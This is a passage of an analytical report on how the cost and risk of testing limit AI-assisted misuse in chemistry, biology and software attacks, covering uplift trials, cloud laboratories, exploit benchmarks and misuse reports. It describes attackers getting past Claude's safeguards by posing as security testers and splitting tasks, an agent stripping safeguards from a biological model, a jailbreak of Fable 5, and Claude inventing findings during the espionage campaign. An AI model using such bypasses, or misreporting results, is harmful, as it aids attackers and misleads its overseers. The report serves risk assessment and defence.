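No group in these trials received better or faster feedback than another, which is the most important gap for the question of test cost. A trial could fill this gap by giving everyone the same partly wrong instructions for a harmless task. Some people would get their test results the next day and others a week later. Half of each group would also get a note from an expert identifying the step that had failed. Comparing how much the faster results and the notes each raised the success rate would show whether delay or diagnosis is the larger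 obstacle.

METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, plus more than a year of work by a team of four, so a trial with four groups would be expensive. Cell culture would probably suit the experiment best. More than half of the beginners succeeded at it without AI, so detecting a difference between the groups would require far fewer people than it would for a task that almost everyone fails.

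## Chemistry, hands-on skill and automated laboratories

Nobody appears to have published a chemistry trial like the one in Boston, in which beginners attempted real laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The evidence on chemical misuse consists of expert argument, a few past cases and demonstrations in harmless research. Secrecy is part of the reason. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and colleagues, states that those who hold the key evidence about malicious actors keep it confidential, and that testing is often prohibited because the weapons are so dangerous.

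A trial could avoid some of these problems by using a harmless substitute, as the biology trials did. Gupta et al. (2026) propose a common design for studies of whether AI models help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They point out that existing studies are hard to compare because they use different definitions of non-experts, different baselines and different scoring methods. But their design measures only how well people plan, not how well they do laboratory work.

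Developers mostly test what a model knows about chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, a set of chemical images, and studies of how much the model helps people. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on such tests, argues that developers treat biology as a stand-in for chemistry. Its example is OpenAI, which puts the two in one risk category and uses biology tests to judge whether a model has reached the category's thresholds. Chemistry is probably easier to test than biology, so a model could become useful for one well before the other.

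### Faster feedback, more dangerous tests

A chemical product is usually quicker to check than a living one. A chemist can often use an instrument to find out what a sample contains on the day of the reaction, while cells have to grow before anyone can see whether a procedure worked. Some biology avoids this delay. For example, researchers using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of extracted cell parts, can also measure their results the same day.

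Chemists can also often analyse the product of each reaction in a procedure before starting the next, so they can tell which reaction failed.

The repair model gives a rough idea of how much it helps to check the product of every reaction. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) uses three reactions a day as the pace of a chemist working by hand. Suppose a procedure has ten reactions, each with a 70% chance that its instructions are right. A chemist who checks every product needs 14.3 reactions on average (10/0.7), or about five working days. Someone who can check only the final product, and starts again with a new answer after each failure, needs an average of 35.4 complete runs, which is 354 reactions or about 24 working weeks. The times in the earlier example ranged from five minutes for software to two years for a slow biological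 procedure.

These estimates assume perfect technique, a suitable instrument, and enough material left from the last good reaction to try again. They also assume that the tester has the training to operate the instrument and interpret its results. *LLMs as Lab Engineers*, by Chen, Monshizadeh and colleagues, introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI models can give practical guidance on preparing and troubleshooting the machines that separate a chemical mixture and identify its parts. Someone without such a machine, or without the skill to use it, is closer to the 24-week case.

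Testing is also more dangerous in chemistry than in software. A failed reaction may cause a fire or release a poisonous gas, and if the product is toxic, even a successful test is dangerous. Buying the materials and equipment may also attract attention.

The risks of discovery and injury both reduce the number of tests a person can expect to complete. In the repair model, with a 2% risk of discovery per test, someone with a ten-step answer had a 58% chance of success when failures were uninformative and 90% when they were informative. If the risk of injury raises the total to 5% per test, those chances fall to 35% and 77%. The 5% is invented, but the comparison shows that added risk most reduces the chance of success for people who learn least from each failure.

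*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), says illicit production of chemical weapons has historically been difficult because it required both experience and supplies. Producers had to know how to troubleshoot, improve reaction conditions and work at larger scale. They also needed starting chemicals, specialised equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now make planning easier and faster by suggesting the order of reactions and the conditions for each, but they help much less with obtaining chemicals and equipment.

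### Making a substance and producing an effect

A chemist can use an instrument to confirm that they have made a particular substance, but not that it would cause the harm an attacker intends, because that also depends on what happens outside the laboratory. Fully testing for that harm would be an attack in itself, or close to one. An attacker therefore gets fairly good feedback on whether they have made the substance and very little on whether it would cause the intended harm.

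According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars made a nerve agent and released it in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, but killed only 13 people. One attack can't establish how hard each stage is in general, but it does show that making a toxic substance doesn't guarantee mass casualties.

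The chance of repair, R, in the earlier formula is then the chance of making the substance multiplied by the chance of producing the effect once it exists. If AI raised the first from 10% to 50% and the second stayed at 10%, the overall chance would rise from 1% to 5%. This fivefold increase would be serious if the harm is large, but 95% of attempts would still fail. The same help would add almost nothing for someone who could already make the substance.

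Researchers have studied the second stage less. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio said that the operational side of developing biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side. Most tests of AI models concern making a pathogen, so a model could score well on them while its help with the operational side remained unknown. The same is probably true of chemistry.

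### Can written guidance replace practice?

If tacit knowledge is essential, even an accurate leaked answer is of limited use to a beginner. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. As evidence against the tacit-knowledge barrier, it cites a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who carried out difficult chemical work and built the bomb he used in a 2011 attack.

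*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the RAND paper, describes how he learned. He found information online, chose between methods, and repeatedly solved problems that his sources had not prepared him for. He also kept notes, both as a record and to instruct others. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology used to handle animal viruses.

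Their argument also depends on defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. They propose dividing it into separate capabilities and checking whether an AI model can explain each one. In conversations with three models from 2024, they found the guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA accurate, but they didn't test whether a beginner could carry it out. In the Boston trial, beginners with newer models did no better on the core tasks than beginners with only the internet.

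Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in a Georgetown University journal. She argues that written instructions always leave out part of what their writers know, and that nobody can use them unchanged elsewhere because water, equipment, ingredients and local expertise differ. By her account, one Soviet plant had extensive protocols and samples but still needed five years to reproduce a biological weapon, including three years of adapting the process after its designers had come to help.

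She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, especially when they work side by side. But a skilled worker may do something essential without noticing it, and so can't write it down. Teams also develop shared knowledge that no single member has, and lose much of it when they disband. Secret programmes are particularly bad at building this knowledge, because the precautions that prevent detection also keep people from learning from one another.

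Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most direct objection to AI assistance is that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. An expert can judge the advice better but still has to confirm it in the laboratory. This matters because the models in the Boston trial often gave beginners wrong advice.

An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), takes a position between these two. It divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. AI assistants would still be largely unable to help with bodily skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette. Undocumented adjustments to a procedure are easier to convey because somebody could describe them. The third kind, communal knowledge, comes from combining several areas of expertise, and according to the paper, AI assistants would probably help there too.

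Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably disagree about communal knowledge, but she uses the term differently, to mean what a particular team learns by working together, including habits and ways of organising the work. An AI model can plausibly combine published chemistry with published engineering, but it can't as easily supply what a team learned about its own equipment and never recorded.

Götting offers another reason to doubt the barrier. After an AI model beat most virologists at troubleshooting, he suggested that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they can't hold all the separate facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. This would explain why models, which can hold those facts, do well on questions that seem to require practice, but it doesn't apply to physical skill.

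### What one success can prove

The Norwegian case disproves the claim that difficult chemistry always requires formal training or a teacher. It doesn't show how often someone like him would succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried. People who fail or lose interest usually leave no public record, while researchers study the attackers who succeed. His success would suggest a rate of 50% if two people had made a serious attempt, but 0.2% if 500 had.

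The case is also weak evidence about uplift, because AI could matter only to people who would have failed without it. He succeeded in 2011 with ordinary online sources, so AI would have added nothing to his chance of eventual success, although it might have saved him time.

His success also does not carry over easily to viruses. Brent and McKelvey compare the complexity of the two kinds of work, but a complex procedure with quick, clear results may be easier to learn alone than a simpler one whose failures appear a week later without an explanation. If he could see some of his mistakes soon after making them, he had an advantage that a beginner growing cells often lacks.

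Although the success rate is unknown, Brent and McKelvey make a good argument that even a low rate is worrying when a single success could cause enormous harm. If 1,000 people each had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 86%. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* argues that AI could also increase the number who try, because an assistant that makes a laboratory task seem achievable may encourage people to attempt it, whether or not it helps them much.

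Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical evidence has a similar weakness, because she too relies on selected cases. A factory producing a weapon in quantity faces problems that a person making a small amount may never meet. Her best reply is that someone working on a small scale still has to adapt instructions to local conditions and join the stages together. A lone attacker also has to do all the work that a programme would divide between specialists. The Norwegian completed every stage of his project, but that shows only that one person could do so for one kind of weapon.

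Both sides' main examples involve people who learned by testing. The Norwegian got his result by troubleshooting, and the Soviet plant spent three years on experiments even after it had expert help. This suggests that repeated trials can replace some of what a teacher would provide, if they are cheap, safe and informative enough. If so, the tacit-knowledge barrier depends partly on how difficult testing is. It should be lower in chemistry than in work with living systems, and it should fall in either field if testing gets easier. Manual skill and the organisation of a large project would remain obstacles for longer.

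### AI help with diagnosing failures

An AI model can make each failed test more informative by suggesting what went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute tests this ability with written questions about common laboratory problems. Experts answered 44% of the biology questions and 38% of the chemistry questions correctly. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The best model's biology score was almost 90% higher than the experts', which implies about 83%.

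A beginner may not know how to describe a failure, so the institute also tests models with photographs. Its questions cover tasks such as recognising colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination and reading test equipment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of questions. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 they beat the expert scores for the first time.

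This could provide some of the help a supervisor gives by watching a beginner work. But a photograph shows only visible faults. It may reveal contamination, but not that a clear liquid has the wrong concentration. The questions also have answers that graders can mark, whereas a real failure may have several causes or no identifiable cause.

There is less evidence that such advice helps people at the bench. The institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it has published few details. Persistence may explain the link, because more persistent people may both ask more questions and repeat more experiments. In the Boston trial, heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

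The institute found a clearer benefit for planning. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with non-experts who had only the internet. As in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, the benefit for written planning is much larger than any benefit the Boston trial found in a laboratory.

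A misuser who wants this help from a guarded model has to get past its safeguards again, this time with a description or picture of the failed experiment. An unguarded model would avoid that problem but may give worse advice.

### Thousands of tests at a time

Three OpenAI projects went further and let a model's suggestions determine real experiments. In the first, described in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, and GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), the model proposed changes, scientists carried them out by hand and reported the results, and the model then proposed the next changes.

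The model took over much of the diagnosis, while people still did the physical work. This can reduce the number of experiments needed to reach a good result, but the time each experiment takes still depends on the people and the cells.

The other two projects used robots. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In the chemistry project, GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, the company Molecule.one's system for planning experiments and running them in an automated laboratory. The project's goal was to improve a reaction that joins carbon and nitrogen atoms and is useful for making medicines.

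| | Protein project, with Ginkgo | Chemistry project, with Molecule.one |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions run | More than 36,000 | 10,080 |
| Rounds of experiments | Six | Two |
| Time | Two months for the three rounds that produced the record | Three months, from the first prompt to outside review |
| Main result | Protein cost 40% less per gram than the previous best | Average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% |
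| Work left to people | Handling ingredients and improving procedures | Choosing proposals, correcting plans, preparing materials and repeating key reactions |

The protein project cut the cost of the protein it produced by 40%, but the cost of each test fell by less. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the paper behind the announcement, reports that a litre of the mixture also produced 27% more protein. If both figures describe the same recipe, the ingredients for a given reaction volume cost about 24% less (0.6 × 1.27 = 0.76). This excludes the robots and staff, which an outsider would also have to pay for.

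Automation cut the average time per reaction, but each round of experiments still took weeks. In the chemistry project, the laboratory completed an average of one reaction every 13 minutes over the three months. A chemist working by hand at three a day would have needed more than a decade to complete as many. But there were only two rounds, so the model had just one chance to learn from the results and try something new. The protein project measured its reactions on the same day, yet its three record-setting rounds took about three weeks each. Preparing materials, planning and analysis presumably took up most of the remaining time.

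Running thousands of reactions at once helps little when each fault becomes visible only after the previous one is corrected. It helps much more when the tester knows in advance which points are uncertain. A procedure with ten settings and two plausible values for each has 1,024 combinations, and either laboratory could have tried them all in a single round. The tester can then run many tests in parallel instead of working out which setting was wrong.

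Robots also make it easier to tell whether an experiment failed because of the recipe or the worker. They carry out each experiment in much the same way, so a failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the recipe. OpenAI notes that single experiments in biology are noisy, and robots can repeat an experiment often enough to average out the random variation.

In the protein project, software checked every design before any material was used and rejected those that the robots could not physically carry out. This replaced part of the laboratory testing with a check that costs almost nothing and gives an immediate result. But the software could confirm only that an experiment was possible, and finding out whether it worked still required running it in the laboratory.

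Success on a small scale might not carry over to a larger one. Most of these protein reactions produce much more in test tubes than in the small wells that robots use, because tubes usually allow more oxygen and better mixing. In the chemistry project, chemists repeated the reaction by hand on a larger scale with 14 pairs of starting materials, and the new method raised the yield in 11 of them. The laboratory's small reactions had shown improvements for 83–88% of the materials tested, so the results carried over fairly well.

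People did more of the work than "autonomous" suggests. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting the AI model with all of the gain. In the chemistry project, GPT-5.4 and Maria generated and ranked thousands of proposals, but chemists chose the four that the laboratory tested. Early results supported three of them and disproved the fourth. In the largest human correction, the chemists removed a solvent that they feared would react with other ingredients, a problem a beginner might have missed.

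These are a company's reports on its own models, and each robot project had a narrow task, one involving a single protein and the other a single type of reaction. OpenAI says that the chemistry experiments involved no toxins or weapons, and that the results are not evidence that the model helps with harmful applications. The experiments do show that a model can use test results to improve real chemistry when experts supervise and a specialised laboratory does the work. No one has tested whether a person with neither could do the same.

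### Who can use an automated laboratory

Few people have a laboratory like these, but some can rent one. A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software, without touching the materials. According to the OPCW, providers sell access by subscription, by agreement with an institution or for each use. Its advisers cite a RAND count of 15 organisations. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that larger figures are exaggerated and that warnings based on them could alienate biosecurity's allies.

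The advisers found automated laboratories mainly in advanced research, but they expect wider use as equipment becomes more modular and companies sell more of it. Governments may speed this up. *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), describes a bill that would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of cloud laboratories. The network is meant to give researchers better instruments and produce biological data for training AI models.

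For now, the gains go mainly to people who already have legitimate access, such as drug company employees and university researchers, who also tend to have the skill to interpret a failed test. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. An outsider would first have to become a customer of an automated laboratory, but an insider who misused an employer's laboratory could combine cheap tests with expert judgement.

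Planning tools are much easier to get. The OPCW's advisers note that some companies offer synthesis-planning software with little or no vetting of users, and that anyone can run some open-source tools on their own computer. A person could therefore get a plausible plan in private but have no cheap way to test it. Having several such plans might be no more useful than having one, because the tester would have to pay for each failed attempt.

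### How outsourced tests can become visible

A customer who pays a laboratory to run tests gives up some secrecy, because the provider knows who submitted the work, what they asked for and what the results were. The OPCW's advisers suggest that providers of AI chemistry tools verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose. They also say that access controls and records of submitted jobs are becoming more important in automated laboratories.

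These records matter more when customers don't buy the chemicals themselves. Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of materials and equipment, but the advisers warn that this may give only a partial picture if a remote laboratory does the work. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, sees a similar problem with export controls, which governments designed before companies offered remote use of fully automated laboratories.

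Repeated testing can itself be a warning sign. The possible signs of misuse listed by the OPCW's advisers include escalating high-risk requests and the rapid development of new intermediate chemicals with no clear research or commercial reason. Someone repairing a faulty answer is likely to produce more of these signs than someone who started with a correct one.

A customer who orders more tests is therefore more likely to be caught. If a provider has a 10% chance of noticing each suspicious job, a customer who needs five jobs would escape notice 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one who needs 35 would escape only 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). The protection would be weaker if a provider missed every job in a series for the same reason, which might happen. Even so, errors in a leaked answer probably make misuse easier to detect, as long as the holder can't find those errors in private.

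In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black consider checks on physical work harder to get round than purely digital safeguards. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no biology background, used an AI coding agent to undo a safeguard on a public biological AI model in one weekend, for about $760. They judge the risk from that model to be low, partly because better ones were already public. They recommend screening DNA orders and overseeing cloud laboratories, alongside safeguards on the AI models, because an agent that can rewrite software still can't produce physical DNA.

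The protection depends on whether providers screen orders. In February 2026, Transformer reported that no US rule required companies to screen DNA orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would. One expert it quoted said a malicious customer might not need to evade screening at all. Where providers do screen, such a customer needs DNA that both works and escapes screening. In a SecureBio test that Anthropic used, AI models could design DNA that met either condition, but none could reliably meet both.

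Someone who tests in a private laboratory avoids the provider's checks but has to obtain the materials, buy and maintain the equipment, do the work by hand and accept the danger. The cheapest tests in these demonstrations took place in laboratories where other people could see what the customer was doing, so a misuser who needs privacy may have to go without those tests.

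## Real targets, where testing software attacks is harder

People who attack software can usually test in private, unlike customers of a rented laboratory. But they test on a copy, and the attack eventually has to run on somebody else's computer, where a failure can have far worse consequences than a minute's wait. The exploit experiments described earlier all used copies, so they probably make real attacks look easier than they are.

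### What a private copy leaves untested

When an exploit crashes a private copy, the attacker can restart the copy and try again. On a live system, a crash may disable the target, and any failed attempt may alert the operators, who can then fix the flaw. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) presents an automated security-testing system designed around this danger, which rehearses risky exploits on a replica so that the real target needs only one attempt.

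Cheng and colleagues also note that reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker may get only one attempt. They were impressed that one of Mythos Preview's exploits for the V8 browser engine worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on chance.

Running an exploit 100 times on a copy of the target lets an attacker fix mistakes in the code and measure its reliability, but no number of runs shows whether the copy matches the target. Suppose an exploit always works on the copy, and there is a 60% chance that the target has the same version and settings. If any mismatch makes the exploit fail, a single live attempt has a 60% chance of success, however many private tests the attacker has run.

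### Twenty-two real thefts

Attackers can make an almost perfect private copy of a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain. Anyone can copy the state of a public blockchain, and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. If cheap, accurate tests were enough, AI agents should do well at attacking smart contracts.

OpenAI and two partners released the benchmark EVMBench in February 2026, and the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. EVMBench concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws, not exploiting them. According to OpenAI, the exploit tasks ran on an isolated local blockchain and used old, publicly documented flaws.

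Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with more combinations of models and agent software, and added 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 61.1% on the original tasks. Five agents attempted each of the real thefts once, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profit.

The difficulties of testing on a live target can't explain these failures, because the agents worked on private copies here too. Each had up to six hours and could try attacks on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. Most spent their time reading code and looking up data without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and some couldn't put the necessary steps together. In a separate test, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 gradable thefts, so recognising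 a flaw was often not enough. As with the agents that failed to crash the Linux kernel, failed tests didn't lead these agents to a better plan.

The comparison between 61.1% and zero is imperfect. The original tasks gave partial credit for draining some of the money, and most came from projects that the models may have seen in training. The tests on real thefts required a net profit and gave no hints. The sample is also small. All five agents attempted the same 22 thefts, so the 110 attempts are not independent. An agent able to exploit 13% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of failing at all 22. Two of the three researchers also have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security company that benefits if customers believe human auditors are still necessary.

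### Have newer models changed the result?

Newer models do much better on similar cases. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 smart contract exploits that became public after the models' training data ended. It succeeded at all 12 in simulation, with up to eight tries at each, and took $35 million in simulated money. Epoch AI, a research group, also concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI models at exploiting flaws.

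The newer model is probably only part of the explanation. The next-best model in the same test took about $20 million, so models weaker than Mythos Preview also succeeded at some of the 12. Either those cases were easier than the 22 thefts or the test conditions helped more. Having eight tries also helped, since a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A real attacker would get the same benefit by testing on a private copy of the blockchain, because only the successful attack has to reach the real one.

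*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its agents had to reproduce 200 past thefts on copied blockchains. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, took an average of 43.7% of the real thief's profit. Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed at all 22 thefts in the other study, took 37.4% with the same agent software. Both studies tested Opus 4.6, so a better model can't account for the difference between its results.

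Hints probably account for some of the agents' success. Huang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw to exploit and which function contained it. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMBench experiment in which hints alone raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 95.8%. Many of the thefts were also several years old, so the models might have seen descriptions of them in training.

The experiment took place in February and March 2026, so its result of zero out of 110 does not establish a limit on current models. Nobody seems to have published results for Mythos Preview or its successors on the same 22 thefts.

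There is little evidence from actual thefts, and DL News reports that security researchers find it difficult to identify cases in which thieves used AI. It also describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that came closer to a thief's position, because the agents had to search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in simulation, at a cost of $3,476, for a simulated profit of $218.

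### An espionage campaign with invented results

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on real targets. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

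The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, so each answer covered only a narrow part of it. The attackers supplied the plan that connected the answers, and used their own software to keep track of the whole attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tried exploits, tested stolen login details and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

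Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the attackers had to check every claimed result carefully, which it considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude did some of the checking automatically, by trying stolen login details on the victims' systems and looking for responses confirming that an exploit had worked. People then reviewed its findings before approving the next step. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors there were, who caught them or how much time they wasted.

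One of these two kinds of error is much easier to catch than the other. A false password fails as soon as somebody tries it, although the attempt takes place on the victim's system and may leave a trace. Catching an exaggerated claim about a stolen document takes time and expertise, because somebody has to read the document and know what is already public. So even in a computer attack, some of the output isn't quick or easy to test.

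### What one developer's account can show

Anthropic's account is good evidence that invented results don't necessarily stop a campaign, since some of the break-ins succeeded. It can't show how much the errors reduced the attackers' success, because good defences might explain why most of the targets weren't breached, and there was no similar group working without AI for comparison.

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the techniques were possible with existing tools. He also complained that Anthropic's account contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Without these traces, outsiders can't easily check the 80–90% estimate. Anthropic's admission that Claude made things up is probably more reliable, since a company has little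 reason to invent faults in its own product.

The case also comes from a group that Anthropic eventually detected because of its sustained activity. A group that made fewer mistakes and needed fewer requests might have stayed hidden.

### Attackers with their own test laboratories

In later cases, attackers did more of their testing in private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that had AI agents write exploits for network equipment, run them on laboratory copies of the equipment and revise them until they worked. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

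A Russian espionage group applied the same method to avoiding detection. It monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software and, when they did, rebuilt the software until they no longer recognised it. The group could therefore partly test whether anyone would notice its next live attack before launching it. It presumably couldn't test for a suspicious employee or a defence it didn't know about.

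People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these operations. Most of the attacks were familiar, relying on stolen passwords, fake emails and unpatched flaws. Anthropic argues that AI's effect on the speed and scale of the whole operation is a greater risk than its ability to write exploits. If that is right, the exploit benchmarks measure only a small part of what limits real attackers, who may not need an exploit if they have a working password.

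These are again Anthropic's own findings, and it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

### Industrial equipment and physical tests

Attacks on industrial equipment resemble laboratory work more than other software attacks do. Industrial control systems are the computers that operate machinery in places such as power stations, water works and factories. An attacker may be able to test on an ordinary computer whether they can get into such a system, but the physical result also depends on the machinery, the safety devices and the people on duty. Testing that result faithfully may require similar equipment or a very accurate simulation.

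The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. In 2011, the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed experts, that Israel had tested it on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. Few attackers could afford such a test, and buying the equipment might expose them.

Causing physical damage through a control system takes two stages, like making a toxic substance and then causing harm with it. AI could make the first stage, breaking into the system, much easier and still add little to the chance of a particular kind of physical damage. The difficulty of the second stage protects less against an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service, because many different failures would do that.

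There seems to be little public evidence on how much AI helps with the physical stage, but a weapons case in Anthropic's 2026 account gives some idea of the difficulty. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and ran a flight simulation. The group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. They had still needed a physical test after the simulation, and when it failed they returned to a service that could detect and ban them. But they had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so they kept some of what they had gained after the ban.

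### How long a fragment stays useful

A software fragment can lose its value when the owner of the target installs a patch. But the patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Writing an exploit from a patch used to take specialists a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020.

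Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that Mythos Preview could do this work in hours. Starting from 18 Firefox patches, it produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. It also exploited eight of 21 Windows kernel flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000. The slowest of these eight took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

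Patches spread more slowly than that. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's automatic update service as an example of fast patching. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Other organisations may take longer. According to Axios, they often have to test a patch first to check that it won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime.

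The change from weeks to hours applies only to writing the exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox tests also used only the part of the browser that runs web page code, so the exploits might need more work to succeed against the full browser.

Faster exploit writing may make some leaks less important. If an attacker can produce a working exploit from a public patch in an afternoon, a leaked one adds little to their chance of success. In June 2026 this applied mainly to people with access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best public model at the time, with its safeguards switched off, produced two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

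Some software stays vulnerable for much longer. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance periods or depend on a single supplier for updates. Many smart contracts can't be changed once they are on the blockchain. Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 involved contracts with a mechanism for replacing the code.

Biological weaknesses are usually even harder to fix. A vaccine or treatment may take years to develop, and there may never be one that protects against every variant of a threat. Chemical weapons exploit weaknesses in the body that are similarly hard to remove. A fragment could still lose some of its value if, for example, suppliers started screening orders for a material it required, but somebody testing slowly may have years before that happens.

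A long useful life can make up for slow tests. The table uses the ten-step answer from the repair model. It assumes that each step is 70% likely to be right, that failures are uninformative, and that each failure is followed by a fresh answer. The times are illustrative, except for the 11 days, which match the Windows example.

| What the holder is testing | Useful life | Time per test | Tests possible | Chance of success |
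|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, on a simple copy | 11 days | 1 minute | 15,840 | Nearly 100% |
| Software that needs an elaborate replica | 11 days | 1 day | 11 | 27% |
| An attack on a slowly patched industrial system | 1 year | 1 week | 52 | 77% |
| A laboratory procedure | 1 year | 3 weeks | 17 | 39% |
| A laboratory procedure | 5 years | 3 weeks | 86 | 91% |

Over five years, the laboratory worker is more likely to succeed than the software attacker who needs an elaborate replica. These figures assume that the worker never makes a mistake, runs out of money, gets caught or gives up, though most people would probably give up long before the 86th test. If the worker carries out only one attempt in five correctly, the chance of success over five years falls from 91% to 39%.

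But the fragment would still exist after they gave up, and someone else could try it again several years later with a more capable AI model or a cheaper way of testing. By then, most machines would be patched against an exploit leaked at the same time as the fragment.

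## How developers judge and limit partial leaks

When a model leaks part of a dangerous answer, the developer has to decide how serious the leak is, often before anyone knows whether the answer works. With a software leak, the developer can run the code and check whether weaker AI models produce the same output. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to force the model offline.

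### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, both running on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies also called officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from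 using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

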